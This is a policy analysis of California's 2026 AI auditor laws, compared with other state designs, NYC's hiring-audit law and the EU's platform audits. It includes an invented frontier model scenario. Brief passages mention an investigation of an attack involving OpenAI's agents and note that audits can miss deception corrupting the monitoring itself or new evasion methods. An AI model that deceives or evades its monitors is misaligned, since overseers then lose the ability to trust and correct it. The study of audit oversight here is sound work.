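The law requires no examination or minimum experience. A firm with no track record in AI could apparently register by paying the fee and filing honest answers. Registration therefore provides more information about an auditor's identity and methods than about its quality, although the agency can adopt further professional standards by regulation.

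The ban is also broader than AB 1405's definition of an AI auditor, which covers someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit. Read literally, it would stop a developer's compliance staff from auditing their own company's controls, because employees could never satisfy the independence rules. The agency will probably apply the ban only to outside auditors, and could make this clear in its regulations.

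The 2025 version was narrower than the later one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described minimum standards for AI auditing "pursuant to any state statutes", with auditors enrolling from 2027. The later definition also covers voluntary compliance audits, which matters because California requires so few.

### Independence and the exemption for accountants

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not take on a covered AI audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself break this rule. The auditor also may not check its own work. For example, a consultancy that designed Birch's procedure for approving new models could not later audit that procedure.

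Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. No one working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer. The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, including any specialist expertise.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends, provided that nobody discussed the job before then. This prevents open bargaining during the audit but does little to stop an auditor from favouring a developer in the hope of a later offer.

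The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code also requires independence and competence, so accountants do not have to follow two sets of rules on the same matters. The law also treats their reports as adequate if the reports cover the required subjects.

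But the exemption also covers any additional standards the agency adopts. If the agency restored the 12-month ban on taking a job with the developer, the ban would bind a small firm of AI specialists but apparently not a large accounting firm that followed its professional code. Accounting firms, most of which are new to the field, would then have an advantage in recruiting staff.

### What the public sees, and what a breach costs

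The registry will show each auditor's registration number and the information it filed, apart from trade secrets that the auditor has redacted from its operating procedure. Anyone will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep those reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. It may share them with other state agencies but does not have to publish them, so a developer choosing an auditor might not know about complaints against it.

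The audit report goes to the developer. It must set out the scope, results and supporting documentation and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiency. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish any of the report or send any of it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

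The penalty for an auditor that breaks the rules is removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The agency must first explain its reasons and give the auditor a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. When an accountant or accounting firm is at fault, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

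AB 1405 sets no fines. A firm that lost its registration could no longer sell covered audits, which would be serious for one that depends on them but would matter little to a consultancy that does them as a sideline. A firm that never registered has no registration to lose, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on other laws against it, such as California's ban on unlawful business practices.

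An audit firm also may not stop its employees from reporting suspected breaches of AB 1405 to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, and may not retaliate against those who do. This protection could be the law's most useful enforcement tool, because an employee might be the only person who knows that a colleague left a bad result out of a report.

### Does any developer have to be assessed?

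Neither law requires developers to undergo an assessment. SB 813 expressly provides that no one has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. AB 1405 places its duties on auditors. It restricts developers only indirectly, because from 2029 a developer that wants a covered AI audit will have to choose a registered auditor.

The statutes do not require independent audits or assessments, although some news coverage suggested that they do. CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, referred to "new audit requirements". Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible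 framework".

Any duty to undergo an audit would have to come from another law. The Assembly committee found that, as of July 2026, California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI. Lawmakers had removed audit clauses from SB 53, a companion chatbot law (SB 243) and a bill on bias in health-care AI (SB 503). AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about people, still contained an audit clause and was waiting for a Senate vote. On September 30, Newsom signed more AI laws, covering subjects such as dismissals, clinical tools and gene synthesis. The summaries in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mention no outside audits.

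### Audits of children's chatbots

Companion chatbots are the most likely exception. In mid-2026, two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, would have required companion chatbot operators to undergo annual independent audits of compliance with child-safety rules. The attorney general would have adopted regulations on who could do the audits and how auditors should stay independent. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, those regulations were due by January 1, 2028. AB 2023 would have kept the audit reports confidential and started the audits 180 days after the attorney general adopted the regulations.

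OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on August 28 in support of SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that in September he signed a package of bills to protect children online, which includes limits on chatbot sessions. If SB 1119's annual audit survived the final amendments, it would be California's first outside audit requirement for AI companies. The requirement would depend on whether a company runs a chatbot that children might use, not on whether it trains a frontier model, and the audit would check child safety rather than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

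These audits would fit the definition of a covered AI audit, since they examine whether an operator has the controls that state law requires. But it is uncertain whether the auditors would have to register. Under the two bills, the first audits could begin on June 29, 2028, six months before registration becomes compulsory. AB 1405 also must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits required by any other law that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates".

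A chatbot auditor could argue that this clause permanently exempts its work. The agency could answer that the clause was meant only to keep audits going until the registry opened. If the agency won, the auditor would have to satisfy both the attorney general's eligibility rules and AB 1405. TechNet warned the committee in July about this kind of overlap, though it was objecting to the two-level standards that lawmakers later dropped.

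### Why California built the profession first

The Assembly committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, cited a letter from four industry groups to explain why audit clauses had repeatedly failed. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They said auditors had no common procedures, no framework for professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. They wanted certified professionals who would face legal consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who could audit and how, rather than a lack of interest in auditing.

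On this reasoning, requiring audits early could do harm, because developers would have to hire someone by the deadline, and with few qualified auditors they might hire bad ones whose clean reports would mislead the public. Registration lets people criticise auditors' methods before anyone depends on them. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both bills, told the committee that the state needed a baseline for who could credibly evaluate AI and what evaluations should measure. The enacted laws do more to establish who can evaluate AI than what evaluations should measure.

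The committee's explanation is only partly convincing, because the industry groups wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, which would have begun to regulate auditors. TechNet went on to oppose SB 813, and the Chamber opposed it unless the author amended it. The Business Software Alliance opposed both final bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Even once California has a registry, the industry could object to a duty because it is expensive or conflicts with other states' rules.

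McNerney claims that SB 813 codifies one of the main recommendations of Newsom's working group "by establishing independent, third-party evaluations". More accurately, the law establishes a way to recognise evaluators. It does not adopt the working group's proposed safe harbour for independent researchers, which could have produced more evaluations without a mandate.

Two months after Newsom signed the laws, Ziosi and colleagues called for a stronger assessment ecosystem in a Carnegie Endowment study. They expect a robust ecosystem to help policymakers make better decisions, which is a reason to build it early. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, also co-led the working group and has since moved to Anthropic.

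### Will anyone use it?

The main objection to California's sequence is that it regulates auditors without ensuring they have clients. An auditor must pay an annual fee, publish its procedures and store evidence for ten years, but its potential clients don't have to hire an auditor.

The fee itself could be a problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000. With ten auditors, each would pay $500,000, and most small firms would leave. AB 1405 caps fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the Legislature could keep fees lower by subsidising the registry in its early years.

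A voluntary audit also carries a legal risk for the developer. If an auditor for the excavator's developer reported finding no records of rain tests, the passer-by's lawyers would want that report, and the auditor would have to keep it for ten years. A developer with doubts about its product might choose not to commission an audit. The rule that makes an audit relevant in court mainly helps developers that expect a good result.

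Many companies already pay for outside audits, and a hospital or an insurer could add to demand by insisting on a registered auditor or an IVO. Illinois's audit duty, which starts a year before California's registration rule, will give auditors of frontier developers their first guaranteed clients. Chatbot audits could bring more work, particularly for firms that specialise in child safety.

Demand for IVOs is harder to predict because a thorough investigation of a frontier model is expensive. According to The Next Web, the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI provided the credits free. SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but does not mention free computing. The agency will need to decide whether an IVO can accept free credits,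 because some investigations might not happen without them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the bills, according to a Politico report relayed by the news aggregator Byoviral in *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed both in his post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describing SB 813 as infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 as a source of auditor standards. He wants Congress to adopt mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and favours state laws in the meantime. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires OpenAI to do anything, so its support for the chatbot bill is stronger evidence that it will accept compulsory audits, if the audit clause remained in the version it endorsed.

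Anthropic has moved away from the idea that assessors must be in place before the law requires testing. According to the Assembly committee, the company expected in 2024 that testing would become a legal requirement, but thought industry, government and academia should first try out a scheme and gather evidence. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory third-party tests of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other risks.

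The policy framework that Anthropic released with Amodei's essay would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports and the most capable models, and could publish its criticisms if it protected confidential information. The government would also publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and provide or arrange funding so that they did not depend on any one developer.

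Anthropic's plan would give evaluators immediate work and a public audience, neither of which California's laws provide. But six months may be too short to find enough competent evaluators. California avoids that risk, but if few developers volunteer, its auditors could reach 2029 with published procedures and very little experience using them.

The agency's formal work begins when the laws take effect on January 1, 2027. It then has a year to consult its working groups and publish the criteria before the SB 813 deadline. During that year, it could ask developers which assessments they would buy and auditors how high a fee would deter them from registering.

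## How the other states' designs differ from California's

California's 2026 laws set rules for assessors without requiring any developer to use one. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no public body to approve them. Connecticut's pilot and the Ohio and Minnesota bills have the state approve private verifiers and give developers who use them some help in court. Virginia has only ordered a study, so it has no design to compare yet.

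| State | Compulsory for developers? | What assessors examine | Who writes the standard | Who approves assessors | Who sees the results | Legal effect of passing | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | AI models and systems; a company's controls for complying with state law | IVOs propose benchmarks; auditors follow recognised industry standards | Government Operations Agency | Developer | Audit is relevant evidence, but not decisive | None |
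| Illinois | Yes, annually from 2028 | A large frontier developer's compliance | Mostly the developer, in its framework | Nobody | Public and state, with redactions | None | None |
| Connecticut (pilot) | No | AI models | IVO | Department of Consumer Protection | Department; public access depends on the IVO | Evidence in private injury and property suits | March 31, 2031 |
| Ohio (bill, not law) | No | AI models and applications | IVO, if the attorney general finds its plan adequate | Attorney general or advisory council | State; public sees a redacted annual report | Presumption against liability | None |
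| Minnesota (bill, not law) | No | AI models and applications | IVO, with state approval | Commissioner of commerce, through advisory council | State, through an annual report | Presumption against liability | None |

### Who decides what is safe enough

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has kept its own written promises. In Connecticut and Ohio, the verifier proposes how much risk is acceptable.

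California is harder to classify. Lawmakers dropped the commission that would have published safety standards, so the Government Operations Agency sets criteria only for assessors, and each IVO proposes the benchmarks for AI models.

California's registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate standards are available, according to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters. If the audit covers the developer's internal safety protocols, they must also report whether the developer followed them. An audit in California could therefore depend on the developer's own rules almost as much as one in Illinois.

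None of the five designs has a public body set a limit on how often a model may cause harm. CDT says this would be difficult because experts disagree about which risks matter most and it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system. A limit that officials set now could prove badly wrong. This is a good reason to let several verifiers try different limits. But developers benefit from easy promises and verifiers can attract clients with easy tests, so someone without a financial interest should review the limits.

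Ohio's bill has the clearest review of a verifier's plan, because the attorney general must find each part adequate, including the plan's definition of acceptable risk. This requirement is stronger than any review in the enacted laws.

A shared reference document could make assessments easier to compare. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal standards institute NIST as the only generally recognised document of this kind. The group expects states to build on it. Connecticut and California already ask assessors to refer to such documents. But the NIST framework describes a process for managing risk and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so two assessors could follow it and set very different limits.

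### Why a developer would take part

Illinois legally requires developers to have an audit done, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". The law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, which includes failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The fine might cost less than a thorough audit, but skipping the audit would be hard to hide because the attorney general is supposed to receive a copy of the report.

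Ohio and Connecticut both rely on legal benefits to encourage companies to volunteer for verification, but Ohio's should be worth much more because its presumption can defeat a claim that ordinary evidence of carelessness would win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a medical software company pays $4 million a year in injury claims, and verification would cost it $500,000. If Ohio's presumption halved the claims, the company would save $2 million and have a good reason to volunteer. If Connecticut's evidence rule reduced them by 5%, the company would save $200,000, less than verification would cost, and would probably stay out.

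Legal benefits also appeal most to developers that face many injury claims, which is useful because their products may be among the most dangerous. But a developer that suspects its product would fail has little reason to pay for a test. Illinois's duty applies to that developer too, if it is large enough and trains frontier models.

A strong benefit is hard to justify unless the verifier's standard is also strong. Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute made a similar point at an Ohio hearing. According to Citizen Portal's summary, he said the presumption was "only as good as what it's protecting and trying to encourage".

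California offers developers little beyond its rule on evidence. The rule is broader than Connecticut's in one respect because it covers any lawsuit claiming that AI caused harm, so a company could cite an audit in a case about bias or privacy. Any other demand for audits will have to come from customers, insurers or developers that want the information themselves.

### A few developers or every AI model

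Illinois's audit covers only large frontier developers and their management of catastrophic risk. This narrow scope lets auditors specialise, and means that only companies that can afford the audit have to pay for it. But the audit would not cover a model that killed 60 people in 60 separate accidents, because the law counts only deaths from a single incident.

The other states' designs could apply to almost any model, from a medicines chatbot to excavator software, but in practice they would cover only the risks that verifiers choose to assess and developers agree to have assessed. Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers for its pilot. If all five chose medical and industrial products, none would test hiring software.

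Legislators have struggled to combine broad scope with a duty to be assessed. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two failed attempts. Illinois's SB 3262 would have required biannual audits of companion chatbots, and a New York bill would have required some users of automated lending tools to commission an independent impact assessment every year. California's proposed audits of children's chatbots would be an exception if they survived the final amendments.

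The tracker does not record why the two bills failed. One plausible reason is that a duty on ordinary businesses has many more opponents than a duty on a few AI companies, some of which supported the Illinois law.

### One model under five designs

Suppose that Ohio and Minnesota have passed their bills unchanged and all five designs are operating in 2029. Larch, an invented company with $2 billion in revenue, releases a frontier model called Heron that February. Heron and its developer have four problems:

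- **Virus.** Heron can guide a biology student through the hardest step in making a dangerous virus. Larch has disclosed this, but its framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can help with every step.
- **Security.** Larch promised in its framework that two managers would approve each copy of Heron's weights. For 30 of the 200 copies, only one did.
- **Doses.** Heron gives a dangerous answer to one in 500 questions about children's medicine doses.
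- **Hiring.** When employers use Heron to rank job applicants, it ranks older people lower.

**Illinois** is the only state where Larch cannot avoid an assessment. The auditor compares the approval records with the framework and finds the 30 copies, then decides whether they are a material deviation. The auditor also reads the virus test results, but can still conclude that Larch complied, because Larch followed its own threshold. The audit doesn't cover doses or hiring. If the auditor finishes in December and Larch takes the full 30 days to publish the report, the public learns of the missing approvals about 11 months after Heron's release.

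**Connecticut's** pilot finds nothing unless Larch volunteers. Suppose Larch goes to Dosewatch, the invented nonprofit that tests answers about medicines. If 3,000 of Dosewatch's 30,000 test questions concern children, it should find about six dangerous answers, with only about a 1 in 400 chance of finding none, so Heron almost certainly fails. If all the questions concern adults, Dosewatch misses the fault. Dosewatch has no reason to look for the virus, security or hiring problems, although another organisation in the pilot could choose to cover them.

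**Ohio** would probably attract Larch more easily because of its presumption. A verifier using the same test would find the same dosing problem. The verifier could also examine an application that a pharmacy chain had built on Heron, and might discover that the chain's software deletes the child's weight before sending the question. Connecticut's pilot covers only models, so a verifier there might miss the deletion.

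Ohio's verifier might also find the security problem, because it must withdraw verification from a developer that breaks its own AI governance policies. The hiring problem would probably go undetected, because verification would not protect Larch or an employer from a discrimination claim.

An assessment under **Minnesota's** bill would find and miss much the same things as one under Ohio's. The bills differ mainly in how they treat a lawsuit by an injured child's family if Heron had passed. Ohio's lists the misconduct the family would have to prove to overcome the presumption, whereas Minnesota's does not explain how they could overcome it.

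In **California**, third-party assessors could find all four problems or none. A registered auditor could find the missing approvals, because California law also requires Larch to follow its framework. An IVO could test Heron for the other three problems and judge the virus result by its own benchmark instead of Larch's threshold. But Larch decides whether to hire either one and what to ask them, and the law does not require it to publish the results.

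The timing of an IVO's work may also be a problem. The text of SB 813 on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy directs the agency to consider how well an organisation can assess a model "in operation". This could favour organisations that study products already in use, but an assessor should ideally find the virus problem before release.

The virus problem could cause the most deaths, yet it could go undetected under all five designs. Illinois requires Larch to undergo an audit but lets it choose the threshold. In the other states, an outsider could apply a stricter threshold, but only if Larch agreed to the test. Even if an assessor reported the problem, none of the designs would automatically take Heron off the market.

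### Do the designs compete or fit together?

Illinois creates demand for auditors, while California is building a system for approving assessors, so each state's law provides something the other's lacks. The Transparency Coalition presents the two states' laws, together with Virginia's study, as a shared foundation for outside audits. The group has an interest in this view, since it commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

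The Illinois and California laws may overlap in practice. Both require large frontier developers to follow a published framework, so an auditor checking Larch for Illinois would examine many of the controls that California law also requires. If California's agency treated this work as a covered AI audit, the auditor would have to register from 2029 and follow California's independence rules, which would also benefit Illinois. But the auditor could argue that an audit under Illinois law alone is not a covered AI audit, because "state law" in a California statute presumably means California law.

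The California and Illinois laws fit together less well on competence. California will check the expertise of IVOs, which specialise in assessing the risks of AI models. Illinois needs auditors who can assess a company's compliance, and California will register these auditors without testing their skill.

California's and Illinois's rules on evidence could conflict. A California auditor must keep the documents needed to support its results for ten years, but Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy or retain materials. An auditor bound by both laws would have to negotiate a solution, such as having the developer store the evidence securely and guarantee access to it. This may not satisfy California's requirement, which applies to the auditor rather than the developer.

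A clause in SB 813 should reduce duplicated work. Where practicable, the agency must let people reuse reports and audits they prepared for substantially similar requirements, if the documents also meet SB 813's requirements. An auditor might therefore be able to use its Illinois work in applying to become an IVO. A later section covers the separate question of whether one state should accept another's approval of an assessor.

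The voluntary schemes are more likely to compete. If Ohio passed its bill, developers with a limited budget might seek verification there first because the benefit is larger. Connecticut's pilot could then attract few developers even if its verifiers did good work, and its evaluators would need to account for this when interpreting low participation. A company facing lawsuits in both states might still want both verifications, since Ohio's presumption would not necessarily help it in a Connecticut court.

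Combining the existing laws would give Illinois better-regulated auditors but would not solve the virus problem. To solve it, a state would have to require large frontier developers to have their models tested against a threshold the developers did not choose. This requirement would depend on finding enough competent testers, and California has not yet designated any.

Illinois could take a smaller step sooner. California must publish its criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins. The Illinois agency can recommend changes to the law in its first annual report, due a year later, and could propose requiring auditors to meet any of California's criteria that suit compliance work.

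## Whether independent assessors can be found and kept independent

Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, but few outsiders have ever examined a frontier developer from the inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to models than an ordinary customer. The paper proposes a system of deeper audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out, so they have an interest in the market growing.

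### Who could do the work

Evaluation groups such as METR and Transluce know how to test frontier models but have less practice examining companies. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments mostly measure what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, and rarely cover a developer's governance or safety culture. An Illinois auditor will have to examine that kind of internal control.

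Accounting and certification firms, by contrast, know how to check controls and protect clients' secrets, but few have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Some already work on AI, including Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, but stricter accreditation would probably help her firm.

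Newer bodies are trying to organise the field. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, researches and promotes frontier AI auditing. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and may not accept pay that depends on their findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

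No single type of organisation has all the skills an audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that different types work together. A large professional firm could lead an audit and hire specialists in biology, security or model testing. Illinois's competence test would allow this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor with conflicts of interest.

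Universities could supply more assessors. Many graduate students and academics already have the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues propose training them in audit methods. They also want an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity.

Lawsuits may discourage some firms from auditing AI developers. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the auditor, which would usually have far less money. Auditors might then refuse the riskiest clients, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither developer nor auditor liable for harm.

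### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's findings. Higher levels require more access, because the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Access to models | Access to the company | Length | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
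|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with some safety filters on or off | Overview documents and written statements by the company | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal workings; samples of training and test logs; all safeguards removable | Full safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
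| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and computing records | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Several independent teams and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

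The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and that the two highest levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Larch, the invented developer from the previous section, promised that two managers would approve every copy of its model's weights, but 30 of the 200 copies had only one approval. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the approval policy and largely accept Larch's statement that staff followed it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check a sample of the records. A random sample of 20 copies would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of those 30. At AAL-3, the auditor could watch approvals as they happened.

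Illinois's audit does not fully match any level. The auditor can demand the documents that an AAL-2 audit would use, but has no clear right to test the model. The Act also sets no minimum amount of work, so one auditor might interview 30 employees and another none before both report that a developer "substantially complied". Readers could see the difference only by comparing the methods described in the two reports.

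Developers have begun to offer more access voluntarily. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and discusses how to make the results useful. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A developer that grants access voluntarily can usually limit it, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see the evidence.

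### What a deep investigation costs, and who pays

OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing credits for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, an actual figure to compare with these estimates. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no fee, as is its standard policy.

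The credits alone, without salaries, cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Computing was expensive because the investigators used AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. An auditor that checks approval records would need much less computing.

Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but METR still relied on the company under investigation for its largest known expense. Free credits also influence the choice of tools. The Next Web reports that METR's analysis used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. With $400,000 in cash from a neutral fund, an investigator could have bought access to a rival's model instead.

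Large frontier developers can afford these sums. The European think tank interface argues that outside assessment costs very little for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training models. Even a $5 million audit would equal 1% of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold.

The small number of clients is a bigger problem. Suppose eight developers each buy an audit for $1 million a year. If four specialist firms shared the work equally and had no other income, each client would provide half of its auditor's revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of revenue. Even a single specialist firm that audited all eight developers would get 12.5% of its revenue from each.

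A large accounting firm would easily stay below such a limit, because $1 million is a tiny part of its revenue. But a firm that also sells tax advice or consulting to AI companies has other income to protect. Illinois does not cap the share of an auditor's revenue that may come from one client.

### What happened in New York City

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The state designs are open to all three failures, as the example of Larch illustrates.

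CDT cites New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of a failed rule. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year to measure differences by race and sex. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

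These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use identical software but give its score different weights, so that only one needed an audit. An employer without a published report might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

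Employers also had a reason not to publish. A published report could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. That incentive may partly explain why the published results looked so good. The law sets no pass mark, but regulators often check for possible discrimination with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. About 96% of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above that level.

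Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports, because the city kept no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Most of the audits had results consistent with the four-fifths rule, but many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and including those applicants could have changed the results.

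For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 80% of the men's, so the tool just meets the rule of thumb. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 20 men and 20 women, and the tool selected 10 of the men and none of the women, the true rates would be 50% for men and 33% for women. The ratio would then be 67%, and the tool would not meet the rule.

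The city did little to check the auditors' work. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though their firm sells advice on these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

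The Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints, most of which never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found hardly any breaches. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

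Illinois avoids some of these mistakes. Its law covers companies based on their revenue and computing power, which leaves them less room to declare themselves exempt than a judgement about how much a tool assists their staff. Officials should also notice if a report is missing. But the state still needs people who can recognise a poor audit. The city's officials had already reviewed the documents that contained the 17 potential violations.

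### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to Illinois's law because it requires audits of a few very large companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they have met their legal duties, including assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content.

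The act's independence rules are stricter than Illinois's in several ways. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. As in Illinois, its fee may not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations or to justify other measures. Illinois lets a developer ignore the recommendations without explanation.

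Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, about two years after the EU adopted the act, and the largest accounting firms did most of the work. This suggests that a legal duty can attract established firms fairly quickly, even to a new type of audit. In Illinois, the audit duty starts about 18 months after the law's signing. But the number of people who understand frontier models may grow more slowly than the number of firms willing to sign a report.

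The EU's experience provides less evidence about whether audits reduce harm, because the audit duty applied to every very large platform and researchers have no comparable group of unaudited ones. The platforms also still choose and pay their auditors.

### When the client chooses the auditor

An auditor can still be lenient to win next year's contract, even if the law bans fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

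The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. Brundage and colleagues also want other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the payment to come from a source other than the developer.

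Besides pay, access and share ownership can also compromise an assessor's independence. Even evaluators who charge nothing depend on a developer's goodwill for access, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they might assess. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They would not exclude every shareholder, because that could leave too few experts.

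Philanthropic money raises different concerns. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share staff, board members and donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on extreme risks from AI. He names a METR board member who previously advised Transluce, and the head of another evaluation group who used to advise OpenAI. These links do not show that anyone has softened a finding, since experts in a small field often move between the same few employers. But assessors with the same donors may choose to study the same risks, and a new funding body could correct this by paying for work on neglected ones.

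### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

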